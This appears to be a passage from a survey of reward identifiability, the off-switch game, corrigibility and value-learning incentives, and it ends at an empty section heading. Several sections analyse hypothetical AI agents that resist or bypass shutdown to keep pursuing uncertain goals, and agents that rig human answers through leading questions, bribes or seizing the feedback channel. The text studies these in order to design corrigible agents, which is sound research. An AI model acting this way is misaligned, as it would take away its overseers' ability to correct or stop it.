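The impossibility results apply to neural networks because they hold for every algorithm. They concern the worst case, so a particular network in a particular job may do much better. But they rule out a general guarantee that a system will ask rarely and still never make a serious mistake in an arbitrary world. Any such guarantee needs an assumption about which rules are possible or which situations are alike. The training data cannot confirm that assumption. In the tank example, for instance, h1 and h3 fit every training picture equally well.

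## Proofs about what human data cannot reveal

In the tank example, one more photograph would separate h1 from h3. Other reward hypotheses predict the same human choices, so recording more of those choices would not separate them. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data could single it out.

Bayes' rule shows what happens to a learner when the answer is no. For two reward hypotheses R₁ and R₂ and data D,

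P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = [P(D | R₁) / P(D | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)].

If the two hypotheses predict the same data, the first fraction on the right is 1 for every D, so a learner that initially assigns R₁ three times the probability of R₂ will still do so after a million demonstrations. Its predictions of what people do may by then be perfectly calibrated, but the three-to-one ratio still comes from the choice of prior, and no test on the same kind of data can show whether that choice was good.

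Most systems don't keep such a ratio and output only one reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that algorithms for inferring rewards from behaviour differ in the principle they use to pick one reward from the set that fits. The members of an ensemble normally share the same algorithm and therefore the same principle, so they may all pick the same reward even though others fit equally well.

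This kind of ambiguity does harm only if the hypotheses call for different actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise. It treats a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data that reward function would produce. The source cannot separate R₁ from R₂ if f(R₁) = f(R₂). A use of the reward, such as computing the best policy, is another function g. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

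### Differences that do not matter

Language reward models have a harmless ambiguity of this kind. Let r(x, y) be the reward for response y to prompt x, and add to it any function C(x) of the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry probability that a rater prefers A to B becomes

σ([r(x, A) + C(x)] − [r(x, B) + C(x)]) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

which is what it was before. C(x) could be 10 for a question about cooking and −500 for one about law, and comparisons between responses to the same prompt would never reveal it. An assistant only has to choose among responses to the prompt it has received, so C(x) doesn't change which response is best.

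*Helping or Herding?* (2023) explains that C(x) does matter when a developer combines the raw scores of several models. Suppose one model gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1, while another gives A 1 and B 2, and the developer cautiously ranks each response by its lowest score. If the second model's C(x) is 10 higher, the lowest scores are 3 for A and 1 for B, so A wins. If it is 10 lower, they are −9 and −8, so B wins. Both versions of the second model predict the same human choices. To determine C(x), the paper adds a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

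Tasks with many steps have a similar freedom, called potential shaping. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, and let γ, between 0 and 1, be the discount on each later step. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to every state, and define

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each term cancels part of the one before, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. The value of every policy from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

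Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in reinforcement learning to bonuses that are not potential shaping. For example, a robot that earns a point for every step towards its goal and loses nothing for a step away can earn more by walking back and forth than by arriving. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy when nothing more is known about the environment.

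### Rewards that disagree in a new environment

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from demonstrations. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives a simple case where this inference is harmfully ambiguous. An agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path allows it. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in that maze. In a maze where x is far away and y is close, the first predicts that the agent will go to x, and the second predicts that it will go to y.

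Demonstrations also do not constrain the reward for anything the demonstrator could not reach. If the training environment contains no animatronics, a reward function can give them any value and still fit the demonstrations.

The ambiguity can be just as bad in familiar situations. Suppose a demonstrator decides whether to cross an icy bridge and slips half the time. One hypothesis gives +4 for getting across and −2 for slipping, and a second gives −8 for getting across and +10 for slipping. Both average +1, so they predict the same choices while the bridge is icy. After a thaw nobody slips, and crossing is worth +4 under the first hypothesis and −8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any values assigned to the actions whose results have changed, some reward function produces exactly those values in the new environment while matching every demonstration from the old one.

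Their theorem requires a reward that can vary with the outcome of an action. A reward that depends only on the state and the action can't be redistributed among outcomes in this way, but potential shaping is no longer harmless. Such a reward can include the shaping bonus only as an average over the outcomes likely in the old environment, and that average may be wrong in the new one. For rewards of this type, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that behaviour in one fixed environment leaves the shaping undetermined "regardless of how rich the data is".

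Some environments reveal more about a reward than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two environments in which a teacher might train a learner. A reward learned in one works in both, but a reward learned in the other can fail when the learner moves to the first.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of data would leave undetermined even if the supply were unlimited. In the table, a trajectory is a complete run from a starting state, and a fragment is any stretch of steps. "Noisy" people choose better options more often than worse ones, and in comparisons their choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

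| Data | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Policy of a perfectly optimal demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in that environment |
| Policy of a noisy demonstrator | Potential shaping; how reward divides among the possible outcomes of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; steps nobody can reach |
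| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Impossible steps only |
| Choices between lotteries over trajectories | As for noisy comparisons of trajectories, and also the scale of the reward |

Comparisons of fragments do so well because the theorem allows flexible questions, including whether a single step is better than nothing. In the bridge example, a person could say whether they would rather get across or slip.

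Noisy raters reveal more than perfect ones. A perfect rater picks A over B every time, whether A is slightly better or far better. A noisy rater might pick A 55% of the time when the gap is small and 95% of the time when it is large, so a learner can infer the size of the gap from the choices. The learner needs that information when outcomes are uncertain, because knowing that A beats B and B beats C does not settle whether B is better than a coin toss between A and C. But it can infer the size only if it has exactly the right formula for the noise. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that other departures from rationality can also make behaviour more informative to a robot that models them precisely.

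If the learner will act only in the environment where it was trained, most of these sources are good enough for finding the best policy. Perfect rankings are an exception, for the reason just given. Combining two sources helps whenever each settles something the other leaves open. But Skalse and colleagues found that most sources leave similar things open within one environment, so data from several environments looks more promising. Their theorems also assume that people produce data the way the learner supposes.

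### Three explanations of one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that last assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the person's rationality and biases and turns R into a policy π = p(R). They assume the learner already knows π completely, so it can predict what the person will do in every situation, and ask whether it can work out R.

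It cannot, because every reward function fits if the planner is chosen to match. Suppose that Ana always takes tea when someone offers her tea or coffee:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Ana's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Indifferent: follows the rule "take tea" | 0 | 0 | Tea |

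An assistant that accepted the anti-rational explanation would bring her coffee. Watching Ana in new environments doesn't help to choose between the three explanations, because all of them can reproduce her whole policy. Asking her doesn't help either, since her answers are behaviour too. If she says she likes tea, the anti-rational explanation still fits, because an anti-rational Ana would say the opposite of what is good for her.

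Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever an agent does in this state of ignorance, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Crude explanations come very close to that limit. The indifferent explanation consists of the policy and a reward of zero. The rational one assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, which treats every mistake as a deliberate choice. The anti-rational one reverses the signs.

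They then argue that any explanation people would accept is longer, because it must specify which behaviours are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account treats this influence as a bias and paying more for a better wine as a preference, but the policy doesn't label which is which.

This part of the argument is a conjecture and is less convincing. If human brains work roughly by pursuing goals with imperfect planning, a complicated explanation could still be the shortest program for the behaviour. Even then, the intended explanation has a reversed version that differs from it by only a few symbols, and which is shorter can depend on the programming language. If the reversed version is ten bits longer, a prior that halves with each bit favours the intended explanation by about a thousand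 to one, a ratio that no observation of behaviour could confirm or correct.

### Assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree.

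Fairly weak assumptions may be enough to infer a person's values from their behavior. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner with the wrong theory of the student's biases might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't exclude the anti-rational explanation on its own, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows the reward in some of the tasks.

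They tested this with simulated agents in small navigation tasks, using a neural network to learn each agent's planner. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation would, and this hurt the results more than learning the biases helped. *Human irrationality* found more encouraging evidence about partial knowledge: a robot inferred rewards significantly better when its model had the right type of bias, even if the strength was wrong.

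The reversed explanation also fits ordinary comparison data when some raters are unreliable. Each rater i has a trust value βᵢ, which is negative for someone who tends to pick the worse output, and chooses A over B with probability σ(βᵢ[r(A) − r(B)]). Reversing the sign of r and of every βᵢ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. According to *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), the starting point of training determines which version the learner finds. If the reward starts at zero and every rater starts with the same trust, the first update follows the majority, which moves the reward in the right direction if the majority is reliable. The normative assumption that most raters are reliable therefore enters through the program's initial settings.

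Another option is to examine the algorithm behind a person's decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that his hand is better. These goals are opposites, but her call fits both. An observer could use her algorithm to tell which goal she has, because one version computes the odds from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. The observer would still need to know what each part represents, which is hard to work out in a human brain.

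### Choosing where to watch

A learner with a correct model of how people choose can remove much of the remaining ambiguity by selecting the environments in which it observes them. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can build any environment and see an optimal agent's full policy in each one can determine the agent's reward function, except for its scale and zero point, which do not affect the agent's behavior.

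The experimenter first finds the best state by pairing up the states and letting the agent either stay or move to the partner state. One environment can test every pair at once, so each round halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the worst state. In each other state, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. By repeatedly halving the range of α, the experimenter finds the point at which the agent switches, which gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. With d states and a permitted error of ε, the number of environments grows as log(d/ε). For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, fewer than 30 are enough.

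Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also tested a learner that could only place walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the best of many attempts misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. A learner that chose each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible reduced this error to 0.27 after 25 mazes. The better of two methods that chose mazes at random reduced it to 0.97 after the same number.

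*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) extends the guarantees to noisy demonstrations and a fixed list of environments. Earlier work had shown that two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, but not how to choose them using few demonstrations. The paper's algorithm collects demonstrations from each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate, then from whichever environment is expected to be most informative. Its error on the listed environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The proof takes the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, so realizability holds by assumption.

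In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the initial tour did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. A demonstrator who wanders aimlessly around a closed area reveals that no square in it is better than another.

Villin and colleagues prove a bound for environments that are not on the list. The bound has a second error term, which covers the parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but do not affect behaviour in any listed one. Only a better list can reduce this term, however many demonstrations there are.

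### Choosing what people may answer

Changing the form of the question can also restore identifiability. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study anonymous raters who must choose A or B. An even split between the two can have at least three causes, which single answers cannot distinguish:

| Cause of the even split | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with their own earlier answer | Answers "neither" if allowed |
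|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody prefers either, and all guess | 50% | 50% | 100% |

They prove that asking the same person twice measures lasting disagreement, that a "neither" option measures hidden non-answers, and that a learner needs both to recover the full picture. The cause matters to a developer because it makes sense to average out random variation, but lasting disagreement might call for different behaviour towards different users, and many "neither" answers suggest that the question needs improving.

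Asking people about each response separately can provide information that comparisons between responses lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models people's opinions of a response as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. Comparisons cannot identify both, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. Also asking whether each response clears a low bar and whether it clears a higher one determines both numbers. For example, if the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of people say a response clears the low one while 50% say it clears the high one, the mean and the spread are both 1.

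### Which ambiguities querying can remove

Querying can in principle remove an ambiguity if the learner can ask a question that the competing hypotheses answer differently, and if it has the right model of how people answer. MIRI's examples meet the first condition. A single answer about an animatronic would settle that case, so the ambiguity lies in the original data set rather than in human judgement. The same is true of the maze with two rewarding squares and of the icy bridge.

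Querying cannot resolve ambiguity about situations that the learner can neither create nor describe. It also cannot separate hypotheses that attribute different values to a person but predict the same answers because they also assume a different way of answering, as the anti-rational explanation does. To rule those out, the designers have to make assumptions about people, and if the assumptions are wrong, further answers may only make the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

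## Arguments about how an agent unsure of its goal would act

Even if an agent holds the right probabilities over reward hypotheses, its behaviour depends on how it turns them into choices. Soares's animatronics provide a small example. Hypothesis H is that brains matter, and hypothesis S is that smiles are enough. The agent gives H a probability of 0.9 and S 0.1. It can help people, build animatronics, or give up 1 unit of reward to ask a human which hypothesis is right and then do what is best under that hypothesis.

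| Action | Score if H | Score if S | Expected score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help people | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Build animatronics | −100 | 2,000 | 110 | −100 |
| Ask first | 9 | 1,999 | 208 | 9 |

An agent that maximises its expected score asks before acting. If nobody is there to answer, it builds, even though it is 90% sure that building is very bad. Better calibration would not stop it, because its probabilities are correct by assumption. A pure worst-case agent helps without asking, because its lowest possible score is 10 if it helps and 9 if it asks first. Designing an agent to query therefore does not guarantee that it will be conservative, or vice versa. An agent that lacks H thinks it already knows the answer, so it builds without asking, expecting 2,000 from building immediately and 1,999 from asking first.

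An agent needs only rough calibration to decide whether to ask. With these scores, asking has the highest expected score at any probability of S between about 0.05% and 99%. But an agent that cannot ask switches from helping to building once the probability of S passes 5.2%, so an error of a few percentage points could change what it does.

These results assume that a point under H counts as much as a point under S. Dividing every score under S by 1,000 would not change which action scores highest under S in any situation, but the expected score would then be 9.0 for helping and 8.3 for asking, so the agent would no longer ask. Comparing outcomes does not determine the zero point of each hypothesis, but the zero point affects what the worst-case agent chooses. If every score under S were 3,000 lower, that agent would build, while an agent that maximises expected score would choose as before.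 Penalties on disagreement within an ensemble also depend on the zero point.

### The off-switch game

The example assumes that the agent will wait for an answer and respect it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when it would. A robot is considering an action that has utility U for a human. The robot aims to maximise U, but only the human knows its value. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

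A rational human lets the robot proceed only if U is at least zero. Waiting then keeps all the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero. Compared with the better of the other two options, the robot gains

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, considers booking Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright has an expected value of 10. Asking first has an expected value of 18, because there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is worth 30 on average if she does. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob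 is 90% sure that she wants the hotel. Asking is still better, but only slightly, with an expected value of 40.5 compared with 40 for booking outright.

People make mistakes, and a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also consider a human who lets the action proceed with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), so that errors become rarer as more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

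Δ = σ² E[dπ/dU] − |μ| P(C),

where C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The term with σ² grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decision follows U. The other term is what the robot would lose if the switch were pressed at random, as by lightning.

Too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, even though the formula might suggest making it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received a noisy reading of a customer's preferences. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian figure. Raising its uncertainty further made it defer more but produce less value, and this trade-off became steeper as the robot had more actions to choose from. This is a direct argument for calibration, since overconfidence makes a robot hard to correct and underconfidence leaves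 it with little use.

### Humans who are sometimes wrong

Neth changes the hotel example so that Alice's answer is misleading with a small probability ε, perhaps because the line is noisy or because she is deceiving herself. When Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, asking her and following her answer is now worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than the 40 Rob gets from booking outright once ε exceeds about 1.2%. If ε is 2% and Alice says no, Rob still sees a 16% chance that she wants the hotel, and it would rather book because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. Rob is willing to hear her answer but not to commit to following it.

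One could reply that Rob is right to book, given what it believes, and Neth agrees if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers who could not specify the right reward would still be safe, since the robot would defer. If deference depends on the prior, they have to get the prior right instead, which may be just as hard. Neth also points out that the theorem covers only agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes prefer not to receive information, because it might mislead them.

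*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot with no uncertainty never defers to a human who makes occasional errors. If the robot is sure that an action is worth 10 and expects the human to allow it 95% of the time, waiting for approval is worth only 9.5. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) conclude that a robot must represent its uncertainty explicitly to stay under the supervision of people with limited rationality. A reward model that outputs a single score does not represent its uncertainty.

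They add that the way developers collect preferences can make people look less rational than they are. Someone forced to choose between two options she finds incomparable may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she can always rank the options will interpret the reversal as an error and defer to her less. Letting people answer that they cannot choose would avoid this. *The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that if some human values cannot be measured against each other at all, there is no true utility function, a possibility that an agent unsure only about which utility function is true does not consider.

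### What obedience costs

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether people should want a robot to obey every order. In their model, a human gives an order in each round, and the robot either follows it or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the human knows the weights. A robot that infers the weights from past orders and acts on its average estimate does at least as well in expectation as one that always obeys, and does better if the human sometimes errs. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational.

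These results assume that the robot's model includes every feature the human cares about. In simulations with ten features and ten actions, a robot with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than blind obedience in the long run. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features instead of too few. This advice is also sensible for the animatronics case, though extra features can lead the system to ask more questions.

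They also propose a test for whether the robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds. For each order, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone and checks whether those weights would have led it to choose the same action. If they often would not, no weights in its model can explain what the human wants, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, the test improved the results of a robot with missing features and did no lasting harm to one with the right model. The test works because the human gives an order every round, whereas a KWIK learner gets a label only when it asks.

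The test can miss errors in other parts of the robot's model. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a robot that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It watches the human choose that action every time, predicts the choice perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the bad version forever.

### When the robot knows something the human does not

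In the original game the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that a robot may avoid oversight even when the human is perfectly rational and the two want the same thing. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely:

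| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, for an expected payoff of 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, for an expected payoff of (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4.

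If the human knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer to her without loss. But Garber and colleagues prove that if she is given only a little more information, the best policy for the pair can have the assistant defer less. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an agent of this type never keeps running when a vigilant human would have asked it to stop. These conditions include that the agent knows what the human has observed and that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

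These cases are less alarming than an agent with the wrong goal, because the assistant that runs the legacy code serves the human better on average. But a human observer could not easily distinguish it from an assistant that had stopped deferring for a bad reason.

### Fully updated deference

Uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer only while it expects the human to know better. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* uses this to object to the whole approach. In its example, an AI considers three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, equally likely to be the right one. It starts to optimise U₁, sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button, and concludes that the right function must be U₂ or U₃. The AI would score 10 if it knew which of the two to optimise. A compromise between them would score 5 whichever is right, and the humans would score 7 if left to themselves,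 so shutting down is better than compromising.

But the AI might instead be able to avoid being shut down, study people until it knew which function was right, and then optimise that one. This would score 10, minus any loss from the study. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

A designer could try to prevent this by making the AI believe that watching humans will never reveal the answer. But then the AI would have no reason to think that humans act on the right answer, and so no reason to let them take over. Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve doesn't make the AI cautious either, because it maximises the probability-weighted average of the remaining functions as if that average were a fixed goal. In the animatronics example, an agent that had exhausted all the evidence and still gave S a probability of 0.1 would build.

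If the AI would eventually learn what people really value, it does little harm by ceasing to defer, and Arbital grants that building such an AI would solve most of the problem. If it would learn something else, it has the same reasons to resist correction as an AI with a wrong fixed goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about which colour that is. It could sincerely ask about colours without ever asking about paperclips. It has the same flaw as the agent that lacks H, although it appears humble.

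The objection applies most clearly to AI systems that can escape shutdown and learn about people without their cooperation. A system that can learn only by asking, or that loses a lot by resisting, may keep deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted the same limit on their result: a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that agents treat human override as a cost whatever their goals, accepts the off-switch game as an exception if the agent's uncertainty is calibrated, the human's interventions are informative, and the agent has no other way to get the same information.

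### Errors in the agent's own uncertainty

Carey shows how an ordinary programming mistake can stop a robot from deferring to a human. His robot has to choose between a risky action worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one worth 1. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, but the robot gives each value a probability of one half. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, so that the robot computes the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This is either 2 or 54, both greater than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the human says. There is a 5% chance that the robot has this error and θ is 1, in which case the human loses 50. This contributes −2.5 to her expected result, and since she can never gain more than 2, that result is negative whatever strategy she uses.

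Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to follow it. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and updates on what the human says, as the theory requires, but stopping isn't worthwhile under any hypothesis it considers. If the designers hard-code the robot to stop on command, the human can earn 0.9 on average, but a faulty robot will bypass the point where the command works if it can find a way. Carey tries to fix this with two different rewards for shutting down. A large reward makes even the correct robot shut down. A reward equal to what the robot expected from continuing makes it indifferent, so a slight advantage or disadvantage to avoiding the button determines whether it allows shutdown.

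He concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small module with code that engineers can verify, and that it should work even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. Two proposals from 2025 pursue this idea by ranking goals instead of adding them up. Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction strict priority over every task, because a sufficiently valuable task could outweigh any finite reward for obedience. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) begins with an agent that can either shut down and earn zero, or tamper with its reward and earn more than twice the best ordinary amount in every later step. If the agent only maximises expected reward, it will prefer tampering, whatever it believes about the state of the world. The paper therefore makes deference a separate value, ranked above the task. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also does not rely on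 uncertainty about preferences, and studies when best to use a limited supply of human attention.

Designs like these could limit the damage from a bad prior, which reward uncertainty alone does not do. But they don't do what MIRI asked for, because an agent that always stops on command still needs someone to notice the animatronics and give the command.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A conservative agent can also ask for help. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is uncertain how the world works, including what rewards its actions will bring. At each step, it ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. If the probabilities in the animatronics example were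 reversed, so that H had only 0.1, an agent with β = 0.95 would still consider H and would help, but an agent with β = 0.85 would consider only S and would build.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor who can act in its place. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every option has a worst-case value of zero. They prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

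Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent, acting on its own, ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world-model μ. To define c_E, Cohen and Hutter imagine a second world that is identical to the true one until E happens, after which all rewards are zero. c_E is the prior probability of this second world divided by that of the true one. No observation can distinguish the two worlds until E happens, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c_E. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps considering the second world, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or calls the mentor.

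Nobody has to describe E in advance or even be able to recognise it. If no one has ever replaced people with animatronics, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to do so. This is closer to what MIRI wanted than anything in the off-switch game. But nearly every action is unprecedented under some description, and the agent can act only because c_E is tiny for the more contrived descriptions. Which novelties the agent treats as dangerous therefore depends on its prior.

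The required pessimism can also be extreme. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% takes a β of at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over. Their proofs still require the true world and the mentor's policy to be among the agent's hypotheses, and the calculations are intractable for a set of hypotheses large enough to make that a safe assumption. The results on performance and questions hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent will take to reach it. The theorem's protection applies to unprecedented good events as well as bad ones, and it doesn't cover harm that has already happened once.

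The agent does more than copy its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads earns 1 and tails only ½. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however high β is.

### Incentives to influence the answers

Besides wanting to obtain or avoid the human's answer, an agent may prefer one answer to another, as Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. In his example, an agent is split evenly between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it thinks both answers are equally likely, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Its best option without asking is to cause three deaths, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it should ask.

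A slight error in the design reverses this. Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its present, evenly divided values. A future in which it bakes a cake is then worth 0.5, and one in which it causes three deaths is worth 1.5. Asking leads to each future with equal probability, so it is worth 1 on average. That is less than the 1.5 from causing the deaths without asking, so the agent prefers not to ask.

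Correcting the error does not remove the problem if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it predicts that the human will say "cake", but its values will not change until it hears this. Asking is then worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it would not ask. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3, and it would ask even though the answer would be the same. Armstrong lists ways a capable agent might get the answer it prefers. It could ask leading questions, choose whom to ask, wait until people are tired, offer bribes, or take over the channel and answer itself.

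Whether an agent has an incentive to rig the answer depends on how it treats that answer. In the animatronics example, an honest question is worth 208. If the agent treats the answer as evidence about a fact it cannot change, it learns nothing from rigging the reply to be "smiles suffice", and is left with the 110 for building minus the penalty of 1. If it treats the answer as determining which hypothesis is correct, the rigged reply is worth 1,999, which gives it a strong reason to rig the reply.

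Armstrong's condition for avoiding this is that no action may change the expected probability of any hypothesis about values:

E[P(u is correct) | action] = P(u is correct).

An answer may move the probability from 0.5 to 0 or to 1, but the agent must not be able to predict the direction. He calls this conservation of expected ethics. It must also hold given any fact about the world. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths will be easier to produce, and expects to hear that "the moral value is the hard one". Its expected probability for each value stays at 0.5, but it would avoid hearing this because it would then produce one of the hard thing instead of three of the easy one.

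Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets the full condition. He instead proposed an agent that switches from utility function u to v when it receives a signal, with a compensating term that exactly offsets any gain or loss it expects from the switch. This agent has no reason to block the signal, cause it, or protect the mechanism that delivers it. Before the switch, it would sacrifice any amount of v for a tiny gain in u. The compensation also gives it no motive to find out what its values should be. The designers would have to add a separate motive for asking, which would upset the balance that makes the agent indifferent.

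## Experiments with active querying in simulated worlds

An agent that asks a human for guidance has to choose its questions. Researchers have mostly used simulated worlds, such as mazes, video games and physics simulations of robots, to test ways of choosing them. The experimenter knows the true reward in these worlds, so a program can answer in place of a person, and the experimenter can easily measure how far the agent's final behaviour falls short.

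### Two rules for choosing a question

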